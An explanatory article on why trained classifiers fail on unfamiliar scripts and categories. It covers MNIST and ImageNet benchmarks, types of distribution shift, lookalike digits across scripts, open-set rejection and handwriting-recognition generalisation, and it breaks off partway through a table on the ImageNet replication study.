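# Why trained classifiers fail on unfamiliar scripts and categories

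## What a classifier learns and what its test score measures

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a scanned character, a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. Designers choose this list, called the label set, when they train the model, and the model cannot output anything outside it. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on examples that people have already labelled.

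Trained classifiers read postcodes and forms, recognise traffic signs and sort photographs, and on several standard tests they make about as few mistakes as people do. But they can fail badly on material that their training data lacked, such as a new kind of object or an unfamiliar script (a writing system with its own set of characters, like Latin, Arabic or Gujarati). A person can usually tell when a letter comes from an alphabet they don't know, whereas a classifier gives it one of its usual labels, often with a high probability.

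### From image to label

The field's usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with one digit near the centre. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit readers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes how they assembled the collection at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The simplest classifier in the comparison calculates a sum for each of the ten digits by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results, then outputs the digit with the largest sum. It had 4,010 adjustable numbers and misread 8.4% of the test images. Neural networks do better by putting several layers of computation between the pixels and the ten sums.

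*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a typical layout for classifying digits. The input is an image of 29 by 29 pixels. The first layer slides 20 filters of four by four pixels across it, and a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each two-by-two block. A second layer does the same with 40 filters of five by five and blocks of three by three. The remaining responses feed 150 units, which feed ten outputs, one per digit.

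Those 150 numbers are the features: what the network has computed from an input just before the final scoring step. Nobody decides in advance what any one of them should stand for. The final step takes a weighted sum of the features for each digit $k$,

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where $h$ is the list of 150 features, $w_k$ the list of weights for that digit and $b_k$ a constant. The result $z_k$ is the digit's logit, its raw score. Most of the work of recognition seems to happen before this point. LeCun and colleagues took the 50 features of a network called LeNet 4, set aside its last layer, and labelled each test digit by the training digits with the closest features. The error rate stayed where it was, at 1.1%.

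Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose that for some image the digit 7 has a logit of 6, the digit 1 has a logit of 3, the digit 9 has a logit of 2, and the other seven digits have logits of 0. The ten exponentials add up to about 438, of which the 7 contributes 403, so its probability is 0.921. The 1 gets 0.046, the 9 gets 0.017, and the remaining seven digits share 0.016. The network outputs "7", and its confidence, meaning the largest of the ten probabilities, is 0.921. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 100 from all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged.

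### What the training loss rewards

Training begins with random weights. For each training image the procedure computes the ten probabilities and then a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label $y$:

$$L = -\ln p_y.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.08 if the image is a 7 and 3.1 if it is a carelessly written 1. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Cireşan and colleagues made about 800 passes. Before each pass they distorted the digits at random, which in effect enlarged the training set.

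The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct digit in images of digits. Responding to a pattern of ink that helps separate a 3 from an 8 in the training set lowers the loss, so training strengthens that response. Separating a 3 from a capital B does not lower the loss, because the training set contains no B. The network still produces an output when given a B, but it uses weights that were tuned to tell digits apart.

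### The held-out test

A perfect score on the training images would prove little, since a program that stored all 60,000 of them would achieve it. Researchers therefore count the classifier's mistakes on a separate set of images not used in training. This count is informative assuming the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Inputs that meet this condition are called in-distribution. To satisfy it, the makers of MNIST included images from two groups of writers in both sets.

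Under that assumption the test works like an opinion poll. The best system of Cireşan and colleagues made 23 errors in 10,000 images, an observed error rate $\hat p$ of 0.0023. The standard 95% interval for $n$ images is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.0023 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0023 \times 0.9977}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0023 \pm 0.0009,$$

or roughly 0.14% to 0.32%. Test size matters a good deal here. An earlier benchmark of digits from US mail had only 2,007 test images, and LeCun and colleagues recalled growing uncomfortable with it once their error rate came down to about 3%, or 60 digits. The same formula puts that result anywhere between 2.2% and 3.7%.

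Even the MNIST interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the images are independent, but each writer contributed many digits, and someone who writes an odd 4 tends to write it every time. Reusing the test set adds a bias that the formula ignores. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, pointed out that MNIST has no separate development set, and that researchers tend to try several methods or settings on the test images until they seem to have found the best result, which makes the reported error rate too optimistic. He suspected that further gains on MNIST might come largely from random effects and adaptation to the test data. *Cold Case* (2019) later reconstructed 50,000 lost test digits that the benchmark's users had never worked with, so that researchers could check how much 25 years of reuse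 had made the official 10,000 less reliable.

All of this concerns digits from the same source as MNIST. Ten million more test images of the same kind would shrink the interval almost to nothing, but they wouldn't show how the network handles a digit written in chalk, or a letter.

### Two claims to have matched people

Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their method, a committee of 35 networks, was the first to achieve "near-human performance" on MNIST. They trained five networks on each of seven versions of the digits, the originals and six rescaled to different widths, and averaged the networks' probabilities. The individual networks misclassified an average of 0.44% of the test images, while the committee misclassified 0.23%. In 20 of the committee's 23 errors, the correct digit had the second-highest probability. For comparison, they cited LeCun and colleagues for a human error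 rate of about 0.2%.

The cited paper gives the human error rate in a single sentence, where LeCun and colleagues set their best classifier's 0.7% beside "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%". They don't report the number of readers, the number of images or the procedure. Keysers traces the figure to a different paper, by Simard, LeCun and Denker, and remarks that nobody had determined it for the whole test set. The estimate is believable, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise holds that people recognise essentially all MNIST digits. But 0.2% of the 10,000 test images is only 20, and errors that rare can come from flaws in the images or their labels. Keysers shows test digits that could be a 4 or a 9, or a 3 or a 5, with nothing in the image to decide between them, and Cireşan and colleagues found wrong labels among their own classifier's 23 errors. The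 claim of near-human performance may well be right, but no documented experiment supports the human figure. MNIST is also no longer useful for ranking classifiers, since researchers widely consider it too easy, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

The second claim comes from ImageNet, and its human figure is much better documented. Entrants in the ImageNet challenge trained classifiers on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses (hence "top-5 error"). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images and described it as the first result to surpass the human level of 5.1%.

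That 5.1% is one person's error rate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with all 1,000 categories on screen and 13 example pictures beside each. A second annotator, after practising on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong on a sample of 258. Sampling error alone gives the 5.1% a range of about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a lead of 0.16 percentage points is too small to show whether the person or the classifier is better.

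The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions within fine-grained groups, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% arose because the annotator had not realised that the right category was on the list. The second kind of mistake comes from not having memorised the label set and has little to do with eyesight. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had trouble with small or thin objects, colour-filtered photographs, and drawings, toys and statues, where the annotator made almost no mistakes. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their own result did not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people.

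When classifiers make few errors, a test score measures how well they agree with the official labels, including the wrong ones. The winning error in the ImageNet classification contest fell to 2.25% by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the contest. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) later found that for nearly 40% of the images it examined, annotators chose some other label at least as often as the official one. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed every remaining model mistake after merging overlapping categories. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, though part of that estimate relies on a single annotator.

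### Measures for transcription and for rejection

An error rate suits a system that gives one label per image. It works poorly for a system that transcribes whole lines, because one dropped letter puts every later letter in the wrong position. The character error rate (CER) avoids this by taking the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the transcription and dividing it by the length of the true text. If the true text is "postal code" (11 characters with the space) and the system outputs "pastal cod", two edits correct it, so the CER is 2/11, or 18%. The CER can exceed 100%. If a system reads "no" as "nothing", it adds five characters to a two-character text, so the CER is 250%.

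Detectors of unknown inputs need a different measure. A detector gives each input a score, higher for inputs that resemble the known categories, and the user picks a cut-off below which it rejects inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate known from unknown inputs without fixing a cut-off. It equals the chance that a random known input scores above a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three known digits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown letters score 0.7 and 0.3. The digit scores higher in five of the six digit-letter pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Even so, with a cut-off of 0.5 the detector would reject one of the three digits and accept one of the two letters.

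### The digit reader and the letter A

Suppose the digit reader receives a handwritten capital A, scaled and centred like any MNIST image. The layers compute 150 features from its strokes, the final step computes ten logits, and softmax turns these into ten probabilities that sum to one. The classifier outputs the digit with the largest probability, often with high confidence. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the probabilities would still sum to one if all ten logits were low. Even if every digit had a probability of 0.1, the rule of taking the largest would still produce a digit. The classifier cannot answer "none of these", whatever its weights, because that is not one of its labels.

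The network design that Cireşan and colleagues used for digits can also learn letters. They trained the same 35-network design on capital letters, with 26 outputs instead of ten, and it misread only 1.83% of them. When they trained it on digits, capitals and small letters together, with 62 labels, its error rate on digits rose to about 3%, from 0.77% when digits were the only option, with 0 and O, and 1 and I, hard to tell apart. A test with only the ten digit labels doesn't measure how well a classifier can distinguish digits from similar letters.

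LeCun and colleagues had already met this difficulty in systems that read whole strings of handwriting. Such a system sometimes cuts the ink in the wrong place, and its recogniser must be able to classify the resulting fragments as non-characters. They noted that neural networks can learn to do this if their training includes such fragments. The plain MNIST classifier has had no such training, and it labels the A as a digit.

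## How new appearance, new categories and new scripts differ

A capital A is only one kind of input that a digit reader's training data may lack. A 7 with a bar through it is another, and so is a 4 from a Bengali land record, and each has a different correct answer. Researchers sort these cases by which part of a probability distribution has changed. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

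$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each image appears, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the rule that connects an image to its label. $P(y)$ is how common each label is, and $P(x\mid y)$ is the range of ways people write a given digit. In an in-distribution test, all four match the training data.

### Four kinds of shift

In an appearance shift, also called covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Barnamala* (2026) gives an example with digits in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. It compares two networks that scored equally well on test images from the same source as their training data. On digits that other researchers had collected from different writers with different scanners, one network got 95.8% right and the other 58.85%. Both collections used the same ten labels with the same meanings.

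In a new-category shift, some inputs, such as the A or a blot of ink, belong to no category in the label set.

In a concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes for inputs like those in the training data. For example, a shape labeled 8 in the training data means 4 in Bengali numerals.

The frequencies of the categories can also change. Then $P(y)$ shifts while $P(x\mid y)$ stays put: a stack of price tags may contain far more 9s than MNIST does, all written in the usual ways. If $r_y$ is the share of inputs with label $y$ that the classifier gets right, its accuracy is

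$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_y P(y)\,r_y,$$

so the score can move although the classifier handles each category exactly as well as before. Jiang (2020), in *MNIST-MIX*, pooled 13 collections of handwritten digits in ten languages and used 100 labels, ten per language. His network scored 90.22% on the pooled test set, in which English digits made up more than a third of the images. Had all 100 labels been equally common, the same network would have scored 66.61%.

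Changing how common each digit is also changes the best answer for ambiguous images. When 4s and 9s are equally common, a scrawl might have a 60% chance of being a 9 and a 40% chance of being a 4. If 4s are instead three times as common as 9s, the relative weights become 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the 4 and 0.6 for the 9, so "4" is the better answer and is right two times in three.

Authors define these kinds of shift differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as any change in $P(y\mid x)$, which covers both new categories and concept shift. Taken literally, this definition also includes the scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. It seems better to keep the cases apart, because they call for different behaviour. A digit reader should refuse to label the A but should label the Bengali 4 correctly. The cases also differ in how they can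 be detected. As Tamang and colleagues note, $P(y\mid x)$ can change while $P(x)$ does not, and in that case the change cannot be detected from the images alone.

### Digits that look alike and mean different things

A classifier trained on Western digits can keep its ten labels when it is given Arabic-Indic digits, which many countries use with the Arabic script, but only some of the familiar shapes keep their values. The Arabic-Indic one and nine, ١ and ٩, resemble the Western 1 and 9, but the five, ٥, looks like a 0, and the six, ٦, looks rather like a 7. Similarly, the Bengali four, ৪, looks like a Western 8.

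A better classifier does not necessarily help when two scripts use the same shape for different digits. The Bengali 4, for example, looks like a Western 8. Suppose an office receives equal numbers of Western and Bengali forms, with all digits equally common. Half of the 8-shaped images then mean 8 and half mean 4. Unless the handwriting reveals the script, a classifier that receives one cropped digit at a time can be right on only half of them, because the information that identifies the script is elsewhere on the page.

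Prabhu (2019), in *Kannada-MNIST*, measured errors of this kind while checking whether his processed scans resembled MNIST images. He had collected handwritten digits from 65 native users of Kannada, a script of southern India. The Kannada zero is a circle, as in the West, and the Kannada 3 and 7 both look like a Western 2, so he ran these three digits through a network that scored 99.4% on MNIST's own test. For the 47 writers whose digits became his training set, the network labelled 96.2% of the 3s and 95.75% of the 7s as "2", and 94.3% of the zeros as "0". The figures were lower for the eight writers of his test set, at 87%, 74.3% and 82.5%, but he had picked those eight because their digits agreed least with the expected answers.

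An earlier check on a smaller Kannada set gave 100%, 97.7% and 100%. *Fonts-2-Handwriting* (Prabhu, Han and colleagues, 2019) aptly called such answers "correct misclassifications", since the network recognised the shape and gave the label that shape has in MNIST. A lookup table placed after the network cannot repair the result, even when every form is known to be Kannada, because Kannada 3 and 7 both come out as "2" and the label alone doesn't show which was written.

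Some shifts that seem to be only in appearance may also contain a concept shift. *Barnamala* also tested consonants, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on four pairs of letters such as *ta* and *ṭa*. The paper attributes this to differences in how Indian and Nepali writers form the strokes. Guessing between the two letters in a pair would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the networks consistently swapped them. That would happen if one tradition's *ta* looked like the other's *ṭa*, or if the two collections numbered their letters in a different order. The accuracy figures cannot rule out the second explanation.

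### How the task decides the kind of shift

If few writers in the training data crossed their 7s, a page of crossed 7s is an appearance shift, because a crossed 7 is still a 7. Persian digits vary more in this way. *Using SLP Neural Network to Persian Handwritten Digits Recognition* (2009) counts 14 classes of handwritten shape for the ten digits, because people write 0, 4, 5 and 6 in two ways each. A variant missing from the training data is a new appearance if the classifier has one label per digit, but a new category if it has one label per shape.

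Variants of a character can cause many errors even when the categories stay the same. Prabhu and colleagues trained networks on digit images generated from computer fonts, then tested them on real handwriting. People write the Gujarati 6 quite differently from the font version, and the network recognised only 0.7% of the handwritten 6s. After the researchers added 280 real Gujarati digits to the training data, it recognised 95%.

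Whether a Greek θ is a new category for a digit classifier depends on the task. An ordinary digit reader has no correct label for it, but Greek scribes used letters as numerals, with θ for 9, so a system that reads dates in Byzantine manuscripts should output 9. The letter omicron is also a new category for an ordinary digit reader, but a handwritten omicron and a handwritten 0 can look identical, and no method that uses only the image can then reject one and accept the other. Lookalike characters can fool people too. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of computer characters, describes a fake bank address in which a Cyrillic letter replaces an identical-looking Latin c.

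A new script can therefore cause different kinds of shift, depending on the task. The table compares four tasks in which a classifier trained on Western digits is shown the same Bengali ৪.

| What the system has to do | Correct answer for ৪ | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Say which Western digit the shape resembles | 8 | appearance shift at most |
| Give the value of the digit | 4 | concept shift |
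| Name the Western digit, or say there is none | none | new-category shift |
| Name the script and the digit together | Bengali 4 | new-category shift |

If a Bengali digit resembles no Western one, the second task would instead involve an appearance shift, because the digit's value is already one of the labels and only its shape is new.

The required form of the answer can also create errors. *KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that take images and answer in text on 107 Bengali land records. One of them, GPT-4o Mini, answered in Western digits on 97 of the records. The scoring accepted only an exact match with the Bengali text, so "4" in place of "৪" counted as a mistake even though the value was right. Hasan and colleagues point out that such a score does not separate wrong values from right values in the wrong form.

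In typed text, the look-alikes cause no ambiguity, because a computer stores ৪ and 8 as different characters. The shift is then closer to one of appearance, with familiar values in unfamiliar symbols. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large language models numbers in 20 other scripts. The models correctly converted an average of 77% to 92% of them to Western digits, but their accuracy at arithmetic fell by about 66% to 87%. Of the prompt changes the researchers tried, a list matching each digit to its Western counterpart helped most, so the errors probably came more from linking symbols to values than from the arithmetic.

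### Transfer from Western digits to another script

The last row of the table affects how to interpret a result in *Multi-script Handwritten Digit Recognition Using Multi-task Learning* (Gondere, Schmidt-Thieme and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports on separate networks trained on Western, Arabic and Kannada digits. Each scored between 96% and 98.5% on its own script and is listed at exactly 0 on the other two. The paper's main task had 30 labels, one for each combination of script and digit. Under that rule, a network that has learned only Western digits is wrong about ١ even if it outputs "1", so the label definition alone may explain the zeros, without a complete failure to transfer.

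A published score for the more informative test is hard to find. In that test a network trained only on Western digits would label all ten digits of another script by value, with no retraining. Prabhu's three digits at least put a limit on the result for Kannada. Among the writers of his training set, the network can have got the value right for 94.3% of the zeros, at most 3.8% of the 3s and at most 4.25% of the 7s. Even if it read the other seven digits perfectly, which is very unlikely given their shapes, it would score

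$$\frac{94.3 + 3.8 + 4.25 + 7 \times 100}{10} \approx 80.2\%.$$

Higher figures in the literature come from networks that researchers partly retrained on the new script. Jiang trained a network on MNIST, froze everything except its output layer, and refitted that layer on each of his collections. Accuracy was about 95% to 99% on most of the other scripts and 85.7% on Kannada, where half of the test images came from volunteers, many of whom had never seen the script. In *A Novel Transfer Learning Approach upon Hindi, Arabic, and Bangla Numerals* (2017), Tushar, Ashiquzzaman and colleagues retrained the final layers of networks to move between those three scripts and reached 96% to 99%. These results depend on thousands of labelled digits in the new script, which are not available when a form arrives in an unexpected script.

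### A ceiling on accuracy

New categories limit a classifier's accuracy in a way that no improvement on the known ones can undo. Let $u$ be the share of inputs that belong to no known category, and let $a$ be the accuracy on the rest. A classifier that must always choose from its list is wrong on every unknown input, so its overall accuracy is

$$(1-u)\,a + u \times 0 = (1-u)\,a.$$

With $a$ = 99.8% and $u$ = 10%, this gives 89.8%. Raising $a$ to 100% would add only 0.2 points. If the known inputs have also changed in appearance, $a$ falls and the total is lower. An ordinary test set has $u = 0$, so its score is $a$ and contains no information about $u$.

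An option to reject inputs lifts the ceiling at a price. Suppose the system correctly rejects a share $r$ of the unknown inputs and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the known ones, and suppose that these wrong rejections fall equally on inputs it would have labelled correctly and incorrectly. If a correct rejection counts as a correct answer, accuracy becomes

$$(1-u)(1-f)\,a + u\,r.$$

With $r$ = 80% and $f$ = 5%, accuracy in the example rises from 89.8% to 93.3%. But if only 1% of inputs are unknown, the same rejection rule lowers accuracy from 98.8% to 94.7%, because it rejects many more digits than letters. Whether rejection helps depends on the share of unknown inputs, $u$, which the designer often doesn't know, and on how harmful a wrong label is compared with a needless rejection.

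### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A closed-set test uses only inputs from known categories, while an open-set test also includes inputs from unknown ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on $K$ of $N$ categories and then testing on all $N$. The system has to label inputs from the $K$ known categories correctly and detect and reject those from the other $N-K$. For example, training on the digits 0 to 5 and testing on all ten gives $K = 6$ and $N = 10$. With $K = 1$ the problem becomes novelty detection. Research on out-of-distribution detection has much the same aim, but usually takes its unknown inputs from a different dataset, such as photographs of clothing for a digit reader. Those are presumably easier to detect than a 6 is for a system trained on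 0 to 5, so a good result on one kind of test may not carry over to the other.

Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a formal statement in 2013, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. To the usual training error they added a second quantity, open-space risk, which grows when the system recognises a category in regions far from any training example. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 where the system recognises the category and 0 elsewhere. The risk is then

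$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx},$$

where $O$ is the open space far from the known examples and $S$ is a large region that contains both $O$ and the category's training examples. The goal is to minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, in which $R_E$ measures error on the training data and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training on cross-entropy alone includes no such penalty. The digit reader's ten regions together cover every possible image, so all of the open space belongs to some digit.

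### Five tasks for an unfamiliar letter

Rejection is only one of the things a user might want from a system given a θ. Labelling means choosing from a fixed list, and if the list contains only the ten digits, every choice is wrong. Rejecting means answering "none of these", which requires a good idea of what digits look like but no knowledge of Greek letters. Matching means deciding whether two images show the same character, so a system can pair one θ with another without having a name for either. Few-shot learning means naming new θs after being given one or a few labelled examples. Discovering new groups means sorting unlabelled Greek letters by character, ideally into 24 groups, without being given the names or the number of groups.

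Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A digit reader with a perfect rejection rule would reject all 24 letters and still be unable to tell any two of them apart. A good matching system could sort the letters correctly but have no way to detect that they aren't digits.

The distinction helps with the objection to these tests that a network hasn't failed if it mislabels a category it was never taught. Someone who has never learned Greek can't name θ either, and would get every letter wrong if an experimenter allowed only the answers 0 to 9. The objection is fair when applied to labelling, because answering "8" for θ isn't evidence that the network is poor at recognising digits. The right measure of that skill is accuracy on the known categories, $a$.

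The objection does not apply to the failure to reject. A person who knows no Greek can usually see that θ isn't a digit and will say so if allowed. The plain classifier outputs "8", and the program that receives this answer treats it like any other 8. The designers bear much of the responsibility because they gave the classifier no way to decline, but the user still ends up with a false digit in the record. A fair comparison would give people and classifiers the same option to reject, and score wrong labels and missed rejections separately.

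The Bengali digit ৪ (four) is not a clear case of either new appearance or a new category. It looks like a Western 8, so a network is likely to label it "8", and a rejection rule based on appearance would be unlikely to reject it. A person who had learned only Western digits would probably make the same mistake with a cropped image. To avoid it, the system needs information about the script, which has to come from the rest of the page or from whoever supplied the page.

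## How far a test score holds when only the appearance changes

The makers of MNIST had to design their collection around appearance shift, even though it should be the mildest of these cases. Every input still has a correct answer in the label set, and a person who knows the ten digits can usually read them in a stranger's handwriting.

In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau ran a competition to read handwritten digits. For training, teams received a NIST collection of digits that about 2,100 census employees had written on forms. They then had to read digits from another NIST collection, written by 500 high-school students in Maryland. Systems that misread fewer than 1% of the employees' digits misread about 10% of the students'. People misread only about 1.5% of the students' digits, so most of the systems' mistakes weren't due to illegible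 writing. The students crossed their 7s far more often, and they may have taken less care. The employees' digits may also have been unusually clean, because an older program had cut them out of the forms and probably lost many of the difficult ones. The winning team had trained on a much larger collection of its own.

MNIST's makers dealt with the difference between the students' and employees' digits by mixing them. They put 250 students in the training set and 250 in the test set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 student digits, and then filled both up to 60,000 with digits from the employees. (They later cut the test set to 10,000.) This made the test in-distribution, so the standard MNIST score doesn't measure how well a network handles a kind of writer missing from its training set.

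### Kannada digits from Bangalore and California

Prabhu collected handwritten Kannada digits from 65 writers in Bangalore. When he split the digits at random, so that the same people contributed to training and test, accuracy was above 99%. When he held out the eight least typical writers as the main test set, his network scored 96.8%. It scored 76.1% on another 10,240 digits that he later collected from eight volunteers in Redwood City, California.

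Several things changed at once in the Californian set. Many of the volunteers had never seen Kannada numerals and had trouble copying them. The sheets were smaller, and Prabhu used a different scanner on a darker setting. The network recognised 95% of the 5s and 94% of the 2s, but only 61% of the 0s, 60% of the 3s and 57% of the 7s. A Kannada zero is a circle, which a beginner can surely draw, so unfamiliarity with the script is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

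In another test, the network scored 83.67% on 1,280 digits by a single writer and again did badly on zeros. Most of the misread images Prabhu examined from this set were clear to the eye but contained stray pixels and broken strokes, which he thought might well explain the errors. His experiments don't separate the effect of the writers from that of the scans, and eight writers are a small sample, however many digits each contributes.

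### Seven collections of handwriting

*On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind for handwriting, and it covers whole lines of text. The researchers trained each of eight network designs separately on each of seven collections in five languages. They then tested every trained network, without any adjustment, on the six collections it was not trained on, for a total of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 out-of-distribution cases. The table lists the collections and the character error rates of VAN, the design that performed best on unfamiliar collections.

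| Collection | Language and date | Writers | Training lines | CER when trained on it | Best CER when trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | English, 1999 | 657 | 6,400 | 6.6% | 28.6% |
| Rimes | French, 2011 | about 1,300 | 10,000 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| George Washington | English, 1755 | 1 | 325 | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| Bentham | English, 18th–19th century | 1 | 9,100 | 7.4% | 26.6% |
| Saint-Gall | Latin, 9th–12th century | 1 | 1,400 | 7.8% | 39.8% |
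| Rodrigo | Spanish, 1545 | 1 | 20,000 | 2.3% | 38.5% |
| ICFHR 2016 | German, 15th–19th century | unknown | 8,200 | 7.5% | 75.3% |

All seven collections use the Latin alphabet, and the researchers merged their characters into one list of 94 symbols. The categories therefore stayed nearly the same, unlike in tests on scripts absent from training. Averaged over the collections, the eight network designs had error rates of 5.3% to 9.7% on familiar material and 37.4% to 53.9% on unfamiliar material. These averages leave out runs in which a network failed to learn the collection it was trained on.

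The out-of-distribution averages are also flattering. For each target, the researchers counted only the most successful of the six possible training collections, but someone with a box of unread letters doesn't know in advance which collection that will be. VAN's average error is 37.4% under that rule and 62.5% over all 42 pairs of training and test collections in the published results.

The direction of the shift also matters. VAN trained on IAM had a 39.8% error rate on the Saint-Gall manuscripts, but when trained on Saint-Gall it had a 96.1% error rate on IAM. IAM was the best training collection in nearly 60% of cases, perhaps because it has hundreds of writers. Rodrigo has three times as many lines, but one person wrote them all, and VAN trained on it had a 76.5% error rate on IAM.

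Nothing in the design of the networks made much difference. They ranged from 1.7 million to 90 million parameters, and the larger ones did no better on unfamiliar collections. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried picking the saved version of each network that scored best on the target collection, which nobody could do in practice, and the results barely changed.

### Unfamiliar text or unfamiliar handwriting

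A line of 16th-century Spanish differs from a line of modern English in its words as well as its handwriting. To measure the difference in text, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza counted how often each sequence of one to five characters occurs in the two collections and computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\sum_{g} P_n(g)\,\log\frac{P_n(g)}{Q_n(g)}.$$

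Here $g$ runs over the sequences of $n$ characters, $P_n(g)$ is the frequency of $g$ in the training collection, and $Q_n(g)$ is its frequency in the target. The result is zero if all the frequencies match, and it grows when sequences that are common in training are rare in the target.

For the difference in appearance they trained an autoencoder on each collection. This is a network that compresses an image, here to 512 numbers, and then tries to rebuild it. They applied it to the target images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and averaged the squared differences between each image and its reconstruction $\phi(x_i)$:

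$$\Delta_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \phi(x_i) - x_i\rVert^2.$$

Images unlike the training collection should be harder to rebuild.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that account for the correlations among many measurements. One factor correlated strongly with the two text measures (0.92 and 0.84) and less strongly with the error on unfamiliar collections (0.62). Another correlated with the image measures and had a correlation of −0.3 with the error. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza conclude that differences in text matter most and differences in appearance have a modest effect.

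The first half of that conclusion has some independent support. The networks that predict each character partly from the ones before it, and so learn the spelling habits of their training text, had an average error rate of 48.7% on unfamiliar collections. The average was 40.4% for networks that rely on connectionist temporal classification, which doesn't train them to predict text this way.

The second half is doubtful. A correlation of −0.3 means that errors tended to be lower where the image measure was higher. If unfamiliar handwriting caused errors and the autoencoder measured unfamiliarity well, we would expect a positive correlation. The pairs that the researchers show as visually close have similar stroke density, so the autoencoder may respond more to the amount of ink than to letter shapes. Old texts also tend to come in old handwriting, so the text measure probably picks up some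 of the effect of letter shapes.

Their experiment with artificial training data better separates the effects of language and handwriting. They generated 100,000 lines of text in 4,000 handwriting-style fonts, with equal shares in English, French, Spanish, German and Latin, and trained networks on one language at a time, keeping the fonts the same. For one design, called CRNN, the average error rate over the seven real collections was 27.7% when the artificial text was in the right language and 33.0% with the best of the wrong ones, a difference of about 5 points. When the same design trained on real lines from the collection itself, its average error was 5.3%, more than 20 points lower than with artificial text in the right language. Some of that gap must come from old spelling and vocabulary, since the artificial lines were modern, but unfamiliar handwriting probably accounts for a good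 part of it.

The clearest case is the German collection, where CRNN's error rate was 77.6% after training on German and 78.1% after training on French. The training language hardly mattered, presumably because the network could recognize so few of the letters.

### New photographs for an old test

Old manuscripts are an extreme case of shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift at all. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They took images from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same task of picking out the images that show a given category. Then they ran dozens of published classifiers on the new test set.

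Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of them. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, counting only its first guess. The ranking hardly changed, however, and a straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because the 95% interval for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way. Recht and colleagues argue that the drop also didn't come from overuse of the old test set, on which researchers had been tuning their networks for years. Later networks had more opportunity to benefit from this tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a form of overuse that produces the same drop in every network.

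They think the likelier cause is a small difference in how easy the photographs are. For each image they knew what share of the workers had picked it as an example of its category. They made three test sets from the same pool, which differed only in the shares they required:

| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
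| Shares matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
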